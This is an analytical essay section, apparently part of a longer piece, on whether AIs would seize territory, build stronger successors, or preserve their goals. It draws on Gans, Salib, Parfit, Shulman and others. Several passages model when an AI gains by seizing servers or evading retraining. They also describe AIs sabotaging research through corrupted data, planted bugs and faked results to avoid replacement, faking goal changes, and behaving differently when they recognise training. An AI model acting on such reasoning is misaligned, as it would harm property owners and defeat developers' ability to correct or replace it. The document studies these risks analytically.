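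Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask whether abilities like these are enough to prevent costly wars between AIs. Starting from Fearon's puzzle, they argue that the ability to make commitments and disclose information would remove many causes of war, but that capable agents might still lack these abilities or have reasons not to use them.

Agents could settle disputes about strength by disclosing evidence that others can verify. The strongest agents would want to prove their strength. Others would then take silence as a sign of weakness, so agents of middling strength would disclose too. This fails if the proof would expose a weakness or a plan of attack, as it would have for Japan in 1904. A program that both sides trusted could examine their secrets and report only an estimate of each side's chances of winning, but they would first have to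 agree on the program.

Commitments are harder to verify than the example of identical programs suggests. Each AI has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run, and that the other has no hidden copies. If the AIs are different neural networks, each must also work out from billions of numbers how the other will behave. Saklakov points out that finding the best plan in a known environment can be computationally intractable in the worst case, so nobody should expect a general method for checking an agent's incentives. Agents might do better with simple arrangements that are easy to inspect, such as placing disputed servers under a third party's control. An agent could also change its own goals to win trust, if it would still count the result as a gain.

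Agents that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the first example, any share between 60 and 80 for the stronger side would have kept the peace. Suppose the stronger side irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 75, hoping that the weaker side will give in, and the weaker side commits to accepting no less than 35 before it learns of this. Their demands add up to more than there is to share, so they will fight even though both know the odds and can keep their word. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists commitment and trust among the main sources of risk when many AIs interact, and warns that stronger powers of commitment could also make extortion easier.

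People would benefit less from these methods than AIs would. An AI might be able to show people its code, but a government cannot show an AI a program that will determine what its successors do. Two AIs might therefore find it easier to make peace with each other than with people, and they could agree on how to divide what people own.

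## Whether an expanding AI creates its own rivals

An AI that wants to take much of what others own will usually have to become stronger first. In the models discussed so far, it does this by spending resources and remains the same agent with the same goals. People, however, get a stronger AI by training a new one, and they worry that the new one will turn on them. An AI that has to train a new AI to gain strength has the same reason to worry. Gans argued that a clever AI might therefore decline to build anything stronger than itself, and Salib later made the same argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024).

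### A paperclip maker that stays weak

Gans's earlier results, on when a paperclip-making AI would rob everyone, assume that it can buy strength directly. Gans then asks what happens if it can gain strength only by switching on another AI. In this model the maker has a "control problem", and will lose all its resources, if three things are true of the new AI:

- its interests differ from its maker's;
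- it wants more resources than its maker and everyone weaker hold between them;
- it is stronger than its maker.

People who build a paperclip maximizer may have this problem. Gans's Proposition 3 concerns whether the paperclip maximizer would have it too.

Gans's proof first assumes (A1) that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals. This assumption rests on the division of labour, which Charles Babbage applied to mental work in 1832. A paperclip maker might have one AI work out how to turn wood products into usable metal, and another attack buildings and strip them for metal. Each would improve at its own task faster than the paperclip maker could. The second assumption (A2) is that gaining power takes capabilities devoted to accumulating it. Together, A1 and A2 mean that the paperclip maker needs a specialist AI to gain power. Gans also assumes that this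 specialist wants only power and uses every resource it gains to get more. A rule requiring it to hand over unused resources would therefore achieve nothing.

The paperclip maker starts with no strength, so a specialist that gained any could take its steel. The maker therefore ends up making no paperclips if it builds the specialist, but makes some if it doesn't. Gans concludes that no AI with another goal would ever switch on an AI that accumulates power. The result also applies to makers with some strength of their own, provided that the specialist would gain by taking everyone's resources.

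On this account, a research specialist is safe because it cannot take anything, and the paperclip maker can withhold resources from it at any time. The research specialist would not build a power-seeking AI either, since that AI would take its resources too. AIs would therefore improve their methods but not their ability to use force, and would get resources only through voluntary trade. Gans adds that a paperclip AI then could not make people worse off.

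That goes too far even if the assumptions hold, because an AI that only trades can still bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford it. The proof also works only if the paperclip maker has something to lose. In Gans's jungle, the paperclip maker begins with neither strength nor resources, so anyone could take whatever it bought. Unless something protects what the weak own, staying weak is no better for it than being robbed by its own creation. Gans suggests that property rights might provide that protection, but the model does not include them.

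In software, too, research is hard to separate from power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within weeks. Until someone fixes those flaws, anyone with a list of them has a way into other people's machines. An AI could ask a research specialist for such a list and use it to take territory itself, without building anything that seeks power.

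Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a similar arrangement in their book about a fictional AI called Sable. In AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable builds versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field, such as biomedicine, but too impaired to do anything except follow orders. Gans gives no reason why this could not work, although a story is not evidence that it would.

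### Giving the specialist a better goal

The paperclip maker might avoid the problem by giving its specialist a different goal, such as gaining enough power to obtain steel and then handing the steel over. Gans replies that a specialist with this goal would have no further purpose once it had finished, and would have to switch itself off. But it could never be certain that it had finished, since it might be needed again or need more power. Because switching off is irreversible, it would keep running and accumulating power, using resources that the paperclip maker would have turned into paperclips.

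This argument resembles Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose the specialist could hold back 10 units of steel as insurance against an attack with a 0.1% chance of happening, in which 1,000 units would be lost. On average, the reserve would save one unit but keep ten from the paperclip maker. A specialist whose goal was for the paperclip maker to have as much steel as possible would hand over the ten units. It would hoard them only if its goal ignored the steel withheld, for example if the goal was to be as sure as possible of having done its job. Some sensible-looking goals would fail in the way Gans describes, but the argument does not rule out a goal that would work.

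In a column for VoxEU, *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans accepts that the argument fails if AIs can improve without rewriting themselves, or if they can solve the control problem "with perfect confidence". The next section takes up the possibility that an AI could improve while keeping its original goals. As for confidence, an AI could make do with much less. In an earlier example, an AI could keep 60 units by robbing everyone or earn 20 by trading. Suppose that it now needs a specialist to do the robbing, and that an unfaithful specialist would leave it with nothing. If a is the chance that the specialist stays faithful, building it is worthwhile when

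a × 60 > 20

The AI should go ahead if the chance is better than one in three. Proposition 3 covers only the case where a is zero.

### How a successor can learn the wrong goal

Salib considers Gans's assumptions highly debatable and does not rely on them. People fear advanced AI because a capable system could have almost any goal, power and resources help with most goals, and alignment, the task of giving a system the goals its maker intends, is hard. These reasons also apply when the maker is an AI. If an AI designed to make paperclips built a stronger AI to collect steel, the stronger AI might dismantle the hardware its maker ran on.

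An AI does seem to have one advantage over people, because it may be able to copy its own reward function, the code that scored its behaviour in training. Human wishes are complicated and partly unknown even to those who have them. Salib answers that the AI may not care about its reward function. Training can produce goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that coincided with reward during training instead of what its developers meant to reward.

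Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to make them by bending metal. It may come to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a stronger successor on the same reward function, or even the same running instance of it. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, earns large rewards, and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the developers' measure, but the original AI sees it wasting metal that could have been bent. The original has a reason to stop the successor, and the successor, expecting this, has a reason to destroy the original first, so the original would have done better not to build it.

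In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Salib expects such errors to be the norm in highly capable systems because many goals correlate with reward during training, concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones, and developers discard systems they catch tampering with the reward itself. An AI also could not simply copy its learned goal into a successor, because the goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

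The experiment is good evidence that a system's goals can differ from those its developers rewarded, but an AI deciding whether to build a successor needs to know how far the successor's goals would differ from its own. A comment under Manheim's post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that the gap might be small. People have to produce a system that matches values they already hold, while an AI that wants a successor like itself can start from the methods that produced it, which have already yielded at least one system with the goals it wants. In the paperclip example, it might train the successor in a workshop where only bending was possible. The successor could still change once it discovered casting, but an AI that knew its own history would have a better chance of preventing this than people had.

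### The order in which abilities arrive

Whether an AI would hold back also depends on its abilities. Salib considers three: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning what it builds. An AI that can improve itself but cannot see the danger will go ahead, and one that can align its successors has no reason to fear them. If no two abilities arrive at the same time, they can arrive in six different orders.

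| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people, by Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
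| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger of building stronger systems first, learn to improve themselves next and learn to align successors last, because the harder abilities seem to require the easier ones. To recognise the danger, an AI must know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be able to do machine learning research beyond the state of the art. Aligning a successor is harder still, since most ways of making a more capable system would not preserve its maker's goals. Human experience fits this order. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AIs.

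Salib is less worried than the table suggests about the dangerous orders in which alignment comes before self-improvement. Salib reasons that alignment would then have to be the easier problem, and that people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve it soon. This is reassuring only if people and AIs face the same alignment problem. If an AI can build a successor that shares its goals while people still cannot build an AI that shares human goals, the AI has no reason to pause and people have gained nothing.

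### Whether AIs could hold one another back

An AI that would prefer to wait may fear that another will not. Salib thinks AIs could escape such an arms race more easily than people can. They might read one another's code, as the last section described, and a copy could predict what another copy would do. There would also be few of them at first, and the very first would have no other AI to persuade. A small group might even stop people from building stronger systems by corrupting data, planting bugs, damaging hardware or faking results to mislead researchers. It would have another reason to do this, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

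Such a group would be a doubtful protector, because it would need lasting control over what people do with their own machines to prevent anyone from building a stronger AI. A commenter on Manheim's post observes that an AI would more or less have to take over the world to prevent its replacement permanently. An AI that avoids building a stronger AI out of fear can therefore have the same reason to seize the laboratories where others might build one.

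The agreement would also have to include every AI capable of breaking it. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 99% chance of holding back, there would be only about a 37% chance that they all did. The one that went ahead might well be the one that most overestimated its ability to control what it built.

Two anecdotes in the same comment thread come from tabletop exercises, in which players act out a future crisis. In one, the AIs all had goals that conflicted with people's, but they refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't expect to control the result. In the other, an American AI refused to help make AI more capable until people it trusted were in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. These stories suggest that Salib's argument comes naturally to people who imagine themselves in an AI's position, but they are weak evidence about what an AI would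 do.

### When a successor is worth the risk

The AI that could earn 20 by trade or 60 through a faithful specialist needed a one-in-three chance of faithfulness. That assumed it could go on trading if it built nothing. Let r be the chance that it would lose everything anyway, and suppose that a faithful specialist would prevent this. Holding back is then worth only (1 − r) × 20, and building is worthwhile when

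a > (1 − r)/3

If r is 50%, the AI should build the specialist when the specialist has at least a 17% chance of staying faithful. If r is 90%, a chance of about 3.4% is enough.

An AI's own developer can make r high. Manheim argues that models have a reason to refuse to work on more capable AI, because they would be building their replacements, not improving themselves, and their developer would discard them afterwards. But if the developer will replace a model whether or not it refuses, the model has as little to lose as the animals without territories that fight against poor odds. Readers of Manheim's post suggest that such a model might grab what it could in the short term or secretly try to pass its goals on to the next model. It would have less reason to gamble if it expected its developer to preserve it and run it again.

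Rivals have the same effect. If another company's AI is about to build something stronger, an AI that holds back will still have to live with a stronger system that it had no part in shaping. A hopeful comment on the post argues that people race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that AIs will become less unsure as they learn to think more clearly. This would stop the race if AIs that thought clearly put *a* close to zero. An AI that put *a* at 20% would still go ahead whenever *r* was above 40%.

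AIs may also have good reason to believe that they can keep a successor faithful. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that they could work in small steps, with each AI building a slightly more capable successor that it could still trust. Halving the size of each step helps only if it more than halves the risk per step, because it doubles the number of steps. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of changing the goals that matter, those goals will survive all 50 about 60% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they will survive about 95% of the time.

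Anthropic describes an experiment on a closely related problem, in which agents built on Claude studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, an AI that can do this kind of research better than people has some reason to think it could align a successor before people could.

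Some improvements may pose little threat to an AI's goals. Readers of a shorter version of Salib's paper proposed faster processors, more memory, narrow tools, and temporary copies that the AI deletes after each task. Salib agreed that some changes are safer, but doubted that they would produce such large gains. He suggested that "self-improvement" should mean only changes that could plausibly alter a system's goals in unplanned ways. That definition makes the thesis easier to defend but much less reassuring, since an AI that avoided all such changes might still become far stronger. Another reader thought an AI could change itself gradually and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to change them back. The original AI could guard against this by leaving an unchanged copy of itself in charge of the backup, but that copy would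 then have to control a stronger system.

An AI may also be able to expand without improving. If it can already break into computers, it can use the same skills to break into more of them and run more copies of its existing programs. The main obstacle would be the computers' owners. In the passages that AI in Context collected, Sable performs better the more machines it runs on. Gans's assumptions exclude this kind of expansion, and Salib's argument applies to it only to the extent that the extra copies might come into conflict with the original.

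### Models that build their successors on request

By 2026, models were doing much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose the goals, and Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate Claude judged that the best model, from April 2026, beat the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

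These figures do not refute Salib, because his predicted plateau depends on AIs having a say in whether they improve. A model that writes code on request may have no goals that its successor could threaten, or may recognise the danger and defer to people anyway. Its work is evidence that models do not generally refuse to help build stronger ones, but offers little evidence of what they would do if the decision were theirs. The order in which the abilities have appeared does fit Salib's forecast so far. When he first posted the paper in May 2023, GPT-4 could already explain the risks of misaligned AI but was not very good at machine learning research. Models have since become good at much of that research, while alignment remains unsolved.

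Gans's assumption A1 roughly matches current practice, in which stronger systems usually come from training new models. A2 looks weaker, because Anthropic built an AI that could find thousands of security flaws without having to build one that sought power.

An AI's reluctance to build stronger AIs would protect people only if AIs decided whether to build them. At present people decide, and Manheim concedes that a company whose model refuses can keep trying until it gets one that complies. A reader of the post doubts that this would be easy, because a model might recognise its training tasks and behave differently elsewhere. Gans, in the VoxEU column, thought the greater danger was that a person would build an AI whose goal was power, which Proposition 3 does not rule out. Anthropic thinks models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not align their successors. It also thinks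 the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as they built new ones, until people lost control. The new models could then become rivals to both people and the older models, even though no model had chosen to create a rival.

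## What has to stay the same for the agent to benefit

If an AI seizes a thousand servers and its developer then retrains it to want something else, the servers will further a goal that the AI did not have when it took them. In the inequality from the first section, k is the share of the prize that would serve the agent's present goals. How far k falls below 1 depends on what the agent wants and on how much the system that takes the resources has in common with whatever later controls them.

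### Four kinds of continuity

At least four things about an agent can stay the same. The same physical system, such as a rack of processors or a robot body, may keep running. Memory and character may carry over, so that the later system recalls what the earlier one did and behaves in much the same way. The goals may stay the same. The agent may also go on achieving those goals itself, instead of leaving the work to something else.

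A person's body, character, memory and goals usually stay together through life, but in software their equivalents can easily be separated. A company can move a chatbot to another data centre between two messages, which changes only the hardware. A new conversation often starts with the same character but no memory of the last one, and the user may set an unrelated objective.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a scanner on Earth that destroys a traveller's brain and body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars that builds an exact replica out of new matter. In a variant, the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages the traveller's heart. The traveller will die within days, while the replica can expect to live forty more years. The two can talk by video link, so they are clearly two people. The replica will help bring up the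 traveller's children and finish the traveller's book. Parfit holds that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, although the traveller's prospects naturally seem almost as bad as ordinary death.

On this view, a pair of psychological relations is what matters. Two stages of a life are connected when direct links hold between them, such as a memory of an experience or an intention that the person later carries out. They are continuous when overlapping chains of strong connections join them. *What Matters in Survival* concludes that these relations normally accompany identity, and that we should value the relations when the two do not occur together.

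Parfit was asking what people should care about in their own futures. An AI's goals may give no weight to its survival, so a chain of connections that would satisfy Parfit may be worthless to it. Parfit points out that a person can be strongly connected each day to who they were the day before, yet have few connections to who they were twenty years ago. A paperclip-making AI could likewise change its goals a little with each update until it no longer made any paperclips. The first version would then have gained nothing from the last version's conquests, even though the chain between them was unbroken.

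Salib states that the argument against self-improvement is about preserving goals, not metaphysical identity. An AI should neither build a stronger system with different goals nor become one by rewriting its own code, whether or not it would still be "the same AI" afterward.

That question may not have an answer. Parfit describes surgeons who replace a person's cells, a few at a time, with cells like Greta Garbo's. At one end of the range the original person wakes up, and at the other a replica of Garbo does. It is hard to believe that a single cell makes the difference, and Parfit concludes that in the middle cases there is nothing further to know about whether the original person survived. A developer could turn one neural network into another of the same design just as gradually. This causes no difficulty for an AI whose goal is for paperclips to exist, because it only has to estimate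 how many the halfway network would make. But an AI whose goal is to make the paperclips itself cannot judge how well the halfway network would serve that goal without a criterion for which later systems count as "itself".

### Whose paperclips count

In the Branch-Line Case, the replica is enough if the traveller just wants the book finished, but not if the traveller wants to finish it personally. An impersonal goal, such as "that paperclips exist", is satisfied no matter who achieves it. A self-indexed goal, such as "that I make paperclips", refers to the agent itself. The table compares the two kinds of goal in four cases, taking "I" to mean one particular running system.

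| What controls the new resources | "That paperclips exist" | "That I make paperclips" |
|---|---|---|
| The same system with more hardware | The agent gains | The agent gains |
| An exact copy elsewhere | The agent gains an ally | The agent gains a competitor |
| A retrained successor | The agent gains if the successor still wants paperclips | The successor must also count as the same agent |
| A distant copy out of contact | The agent gains if the copy keeps the goal | The agent gains nothing |

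More hardware is the safest kind of expansion for either goal, though Salib sees some risk even in that. A simulated human brain running at enormous speed would find the outside world very slow and would solve its problems differently, so its priorities might change. An AI's priorities could change in the same way.

The two goals differ most over copies. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 paperclips with its own steel, or give up 200 of them to break into a factory and install a copy that will make 900. With an impersonal goal it should break in, because there will then be 1,700 paperclips instead of 1,000. With a self-indexed goal it would lose 200 paperclips and gain nothing, because the copy's paperclips wouldn't count. The copy would also want the original's steel. The two would be equally strong, and equally strong rivals in the two-player contest use up half the prize.

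Copies with an impersonal goal have no reason to fight over who holds a resource, since a piece of steel is worth the same to both of them whoever holds it. They may still disagree about how to use the steel if they have learned different things. Salib adds that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often act in ways that don't match their members' goals.

Salib's example of a self-indexed goal is to maximise the metal that "AI1" bends, and Salib says that copying this goal creates a competitor. If the goal is taken literally, though, the copy would also want AI1 to bend metal, so it would give AI1 its own metal instead of competing. The copy competes only if the goal refers to whichever system has it, or if the copy believes that it is AI1. An exact copy might well believe this at first, since it would have all of AI1's memories.

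Retraining can defeat a self-indexed goal in two ways. It may change the goal, as the last section explained, or the goal may survive in a successor that the agent does not regard as itself. An AI that retrains itself on its own machines might accept the result as a later stage of itself, but regard a separately trained AI as a different agent. If the goal is impersonal, it doesn't matter whether the agent regards the successor as itself. Salib notes that if both AIs got credit for every paperclip in the universe, their success would be perfectly correlated.

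An agent with an impersonal goal, such as making paperclips, can benefit from a distant copy without ever hearing from it. Sending a copy to another star might use enough steel to make 1,000 paperclips, and the copy might make a million if it kept its goal. The journey is then worthwhile if the copy has a better than one in a thousand chance of keeping its goal. Even with a 1% chance of losing its goal every year, the copy could travel for almost 700 years before its chance of still having it fell to one in a thousand. This calculation leaves out the risk that a copy with new goals will come back as a rival, which the original could do little to prevent from so far away.

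### Whether training makes goals self-indexed

Salib thinks self-indexed goals are likely to be the default. Developers train an AI by rewarding what it does. If they rewarded it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip, it would learn very little, since most of those paperclips would have nothing to do with its behaviour. The goals it learns have to correlate with its rewards, so Salib expects them to refer to its own actions.

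But rewarding an AI for its own acts does not determine what its goal refers to. When an AI working alone in a workshop makes a paperclip, it has made one and one more exists. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would therefore earn the same rewards as an AI that wanted more paperclips to exist. If rewards for opening chests can give Salib's AI a goal about keys, rewards for the paperclips an AI makes itself can give it a goal about paperclips in general.

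Training can separate the goal of making paperclips itself from the goal of increasing the total only in situations where the two conflict. Suppose the workshop has a second machine, and the AI can either use a length of wire to make one paperclip or pass it to the other machine, which would make two. If the developers reward the AI only for its own paperclips, it earns 1 by keeping the wire and nothing by passing it on, so training discourages sharing. If they reward the workshop's total output, passing the wire earns 2 instead of 1, so training encourages sharing. Whether an AI learns to care who makes the paperclips therefore depends on whether it trained beside others and how its developers scored the group.

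Even a self-indexed goal may refer to more than one copy of an AI. Developers often run many copies of a model at once in training and use all their rewards to adjust one shared set of weights. An AI that learned the goal "that I make paperclips" this way might take "I" to cover every copy. Salib gives a reason to expect some self-indexed goals, but not to expect that copies will usually be rivals. An impersonal goal is more worrying for the owners of computers in this respect, because it gives an AI a reason to fill captured machines with copies of itself.

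### Improving without changing goals

Gans's proof that a paperclip maker would stay weak assumes that an AI becomes a different entity when it learns and improves. Gans calls this the fundamental assumption behind the result and says that the paper cannot settle whether it holds. An "integrated" AI could instead rewrite itself and still commit its later self to its original goals. Under the conditions described earlier, such an AI would accumulate strength and take everything.

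The phrase "different entity" is misleading, because a separate AI that wanted exactly what its maker wanted would pose no control problem. If an AI that wanted to make paperclips kept its hardware and all its memories but stopped wanting paperclips, it would be as useless to its earlier self as a specialist AI that didn't share its goals.

An AI has good reason to try to keep its goals. As Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a paperclip maximizer considering a switch to thumbtacks would judge both goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would probably keep its original goal. Checking that the goal has survived an upgrade is harder, particularly if the upgrade changes the test the AI would use.

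Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, studies AIs that can rewrite even these tests. Perrier represents the process with three operations: U updates the system, D tells its features apart, and R produces its description of itself. The commutator [U, D] = UD − DU is zero if the order of the two operations makes no difference. If R is built only from D and from operations that commute with U, then

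[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …

where the As and Bs depend on how R is built. So when an update interferes with the tests, it generally interferes with the self-description as well, unless the terms on the right happen to cancel or vanish.

Suppose an AI's test for a paperclip accepts only bent wire, until an update makes it accept any small piece of metal. The AI would have called a machine that made metal discs a failure before the update, but would call it a good paperclip maker afterwards, and none of the AI's remaining tests would reveal the change. Perrier concludes that such a system's identity holds only relative to what an observer chooses to treat as fixed. If the system splits into several descendants, nothing within it determines which is its successor.

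This matters a great deal to an agent with a self-indexed goal, which needs to know which descendant is "I". It matters less to an agent with an impersonal goal, which can count the output of all its descendants. The theorem is also about descriptions, and a system that describes itself differently may still make the same paperclips. An AI could avoid much of the trouble by never rewriting its test, but then it could never correct a mistake in the test. Perrier mentions a design called the Gödel machine, which keeps the background for its proofs fixed while it rewrites the rest of itself. Perrier expects a superintelligence to leave nothing fixed, because maximal adaptability requires it, but an agent that wants to keep its goal has a reason to accept a little less adaptability.

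### Changing goals to get a better bargain

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes serve its present goal best by giving part of it up, if other agents can at least partly observe its goals and it cares how they treat it. In their story, a paperclip maximizer realises that its programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way.

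Suppose people would leave the AI enough steel for 20 paperclips if they distrusted it, and enough for 60 if they trusted it. If it spends half of the larger amount on their wishes, it can still make 30 paperclips, so it achieves more of its original goal and T in the inequality rises from 20 to 30. A visible change of goals can also ease the commitment problem, because an agent that has come to care about the other side has less reason to break its word later.

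In a stranger example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It changes itself so that it hates green paperclips, and lets the enemies find out. They make green paperclips to torment it. Its later self is miserable by its own standards, but there are more paperclips, which is all the earlier self wanted. The change has to serve the goal the agent has when it decides, but need not benefit the agent that exists afterwards.

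Repeated goal changes can go badly wrong. In another of their cases, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new standards, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximizer has made two changes that each looked sensible at the time, and has helped bring about the worst result it could have imagined. It could have guarded against this by refusing any later change that was bad by its first goal, but allies will put less trust in an AI that can still reject changes on the basis of its past goals.

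An AI that quickly became much stronger than everyone else would have no need to change its goal in this way. Such a change protects people only if it is genuine and the AI makes it while still weak. An AI would serve its old goal better if it could fake the change or hide a program that would later restore that goal, so people would have to look for signs of both.

### Copies that accept deletion

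An agent may care more about a whole family of copies than about any one of them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related software copies of human brains that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the aims they share. Some might agree with Parfit that a similar enough successor is as good as survival, while others might be like soldiers who would die for their country. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives Parfit's teleporter, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

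A superorganism could save a worker at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. Deletion would also limit drift, because a copy that runs only briefly has little time to develop new loyalties. In principle, the superorganism could run millions of copies on captured machines and still keep k close to 1.

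Lineages may also have less to lose from war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care about their own lives would face a 90% chance of death if they attacked. Shulman argues that a superorganism would find this no worse than the usual deletion and replacement, since it could build new hardware from the spoils. That slightly overstates the case, because losing most of one's computers is a real setback even if nobody mourns the copies. But C and L would no longer include the value that individuals place on their own survival, which does much to deter human aggressors.

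The same stable motives could help keep the peace. Two superorganisms could enforce a treaty through joint teams of copies from both sides. These teams would inspect both territories and report violations in short public messages. Regularly restoring the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from carrying secrets home.

A copy that cared only about its own future selves might still want them to be loyal to one another. If A splits into B and C and cares equally about both, it does best if B and C also care equally about each other, so it has a reason to change their goals before it divides. Shulman's argument begins with human minds, which may object to deletion. Shulman extended it to intelligent programs in general in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). An AI that had never cared about its own survival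 would be easier to recruit.

### Agents that last for one task

Like Shulman's short-lived workers, many AI agents already start when a user sets a task and stop when they finish it. Such an agent has less to gain from territory if its goal ends with the task. Suppose it has to stop work for 15 minutes to break into a second server that will double its speed. If it starts breaking in with an hour left, it can do 90 minutes' worth of work at its old speed instead of 60. With 20 minutes left, it would do only 10 minutes' worth instead of 20. It gets more done by breaking in only if more than half an hour remains.

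A short life also weakens deterrence. An agent that will stop within the hour anyway loses at most an hour's work if someone shuts it down, and it cannot be punished later. L is therefore small as well as G, so short-lived agents are not necessarily harmless. Making theft spoil the agent's own task would deter it better than threatening to shut it down afterwards.

An agent with an impersonal goal that outlasts its task could gain by leaving stolen passwords or captured servers for the next agent, provided the next agent has the same goal. That is unlikely if each new user sets a new goal, but quite possible if the underlying model has some lasting aim of its own.

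### A self with no outsiders

*Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* suggests that a self-interested superintelligence might include humans and other living things in its idea of itself, and would then protect them as it protects its own parts. Most accounts assume instead that an AI will regard people as separate from itself. The essay argues that a varied living world would be insurance against disaster, as when small mammals and birds survived the one that killed the dinosaurs. It adds that an AI that saw striving to survive as its essence might recognise the same striving in people. The essay concedes that a narrower and more grasping AI would probably do better in the short run. It recommends training AIs early to treat other living things as part of their own group and to think about the very long term.

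One reader objects that selection among individuals works faster than selection among groups, so grasping AIs could ruin humanity long before cooperative groups prevailed. The essay's reply is that a superintelligence could foresee the advantages of cooperation without waiting for evolution. Perhaps it could, but it would still have to survive the grasping AIs in the meantime. Another reader doubts that recognising a feature of oneself in others gives any reason to identify with them. That objection seems right, since two chess players may each recognise the other's desire to win and still play as hard as they can.

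The insurance argument doesn't depend on a wider self either, since a completely selfish AI could keep other species as a precaution. But it could do that with a few nature reserves and a store of seeds, which would leave most people's property unprotected.

An AI that saw all living things as itself might still harm them. The members of Shulman's superorganisms accept mass deletion because they regard one another almost as parts of a single self. People likewise treat parts of their bodies as theirs to remove, as when they cut their hair or let surgeons take out a diseased organ. Such an AI might see taking a farmer's land as moving resources from one hand to the other, but this would still be seizure, because the farmer did not consent. And if every striving thing counted equally, people would not count for much, since by the second reader's figures bacteria of one common marine group outnumber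 humans by roughly 10¹⁸ to one. People would be safe with such an AI only if it also cared about what each of them wanted, and an AI that cared about that would not need to think of them as itself.

### Drift that would happen anyway

The inequality assumes that an agent at peace keeps its present goals, but few agents can count on that. Developers update their models, and long experience may change an AI's goals even if it never expands.

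In the first section's example, seizure had a 60% chance of success. If the AI starts with 60 units, dealing peacefully leaves it with 80. A successful attack leaves it with 150 and a failed one with nothing, for an average of 90. Let k_w be the share of its holdings that would still serve its present goals after a successful war, and k_p the share that would do so after the same period of peace. Attacking is better when 90k_w > 80k_p, or

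k_w/k_p > 0.89

If peace causes no drift in the agent's goals, k_w must be above 0.89 for the agent to benefit. The first section's threshold was 0.83 because it didn't include a further loss. An AI whose goals change also loses the use of what it already owned.

If k_w is only 0.57, attacking is worth 51.3 by the AI's present goals, far less than the 80 it would get from peace if its goals stayed the same. But if its goals would also drift during peace, making k_p 0.6, peace is worth only 48 and the AI should attack. Drift that would happen anyway lowers the value of both choices, so only the extra drift that expansion causes counts against expansion.

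Expansion may even reduce drift. If a developer is about to retrain the AI, k_p might be 0.5, while seizing servers to run on might put the AI out of the developer's reach and raise k_w to 0.9. Attack would then be worth 81 and peace 40. The AI would have a strong reason to seize territory even if it had little use for extra resources, because the territory would protect its goals.

Expecting its goals to drift can also make an AI more destructive, because it becomes less patient. In an earlier example, an AI too strong for people to punish preferred to tax them rather than take everything only if it valued the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. An AI that values the next period 72% as much as the present one would choose to tax. If it also has a 10% chance each period of losing its goals, that value drops to about 65%, and it does better to take everything at once.

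### The continuity that each argument needs

| Argument | What has to continue | When the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Free extra options never leave an agent worse off | The goals of whoever later chooses among them | A later version uses the options for something else |
| Resources help with almost any goal | The goals and, if they are self-indexed, the agent's own role | The resources pass to a system with other goals, or to one that does not count as the agent |
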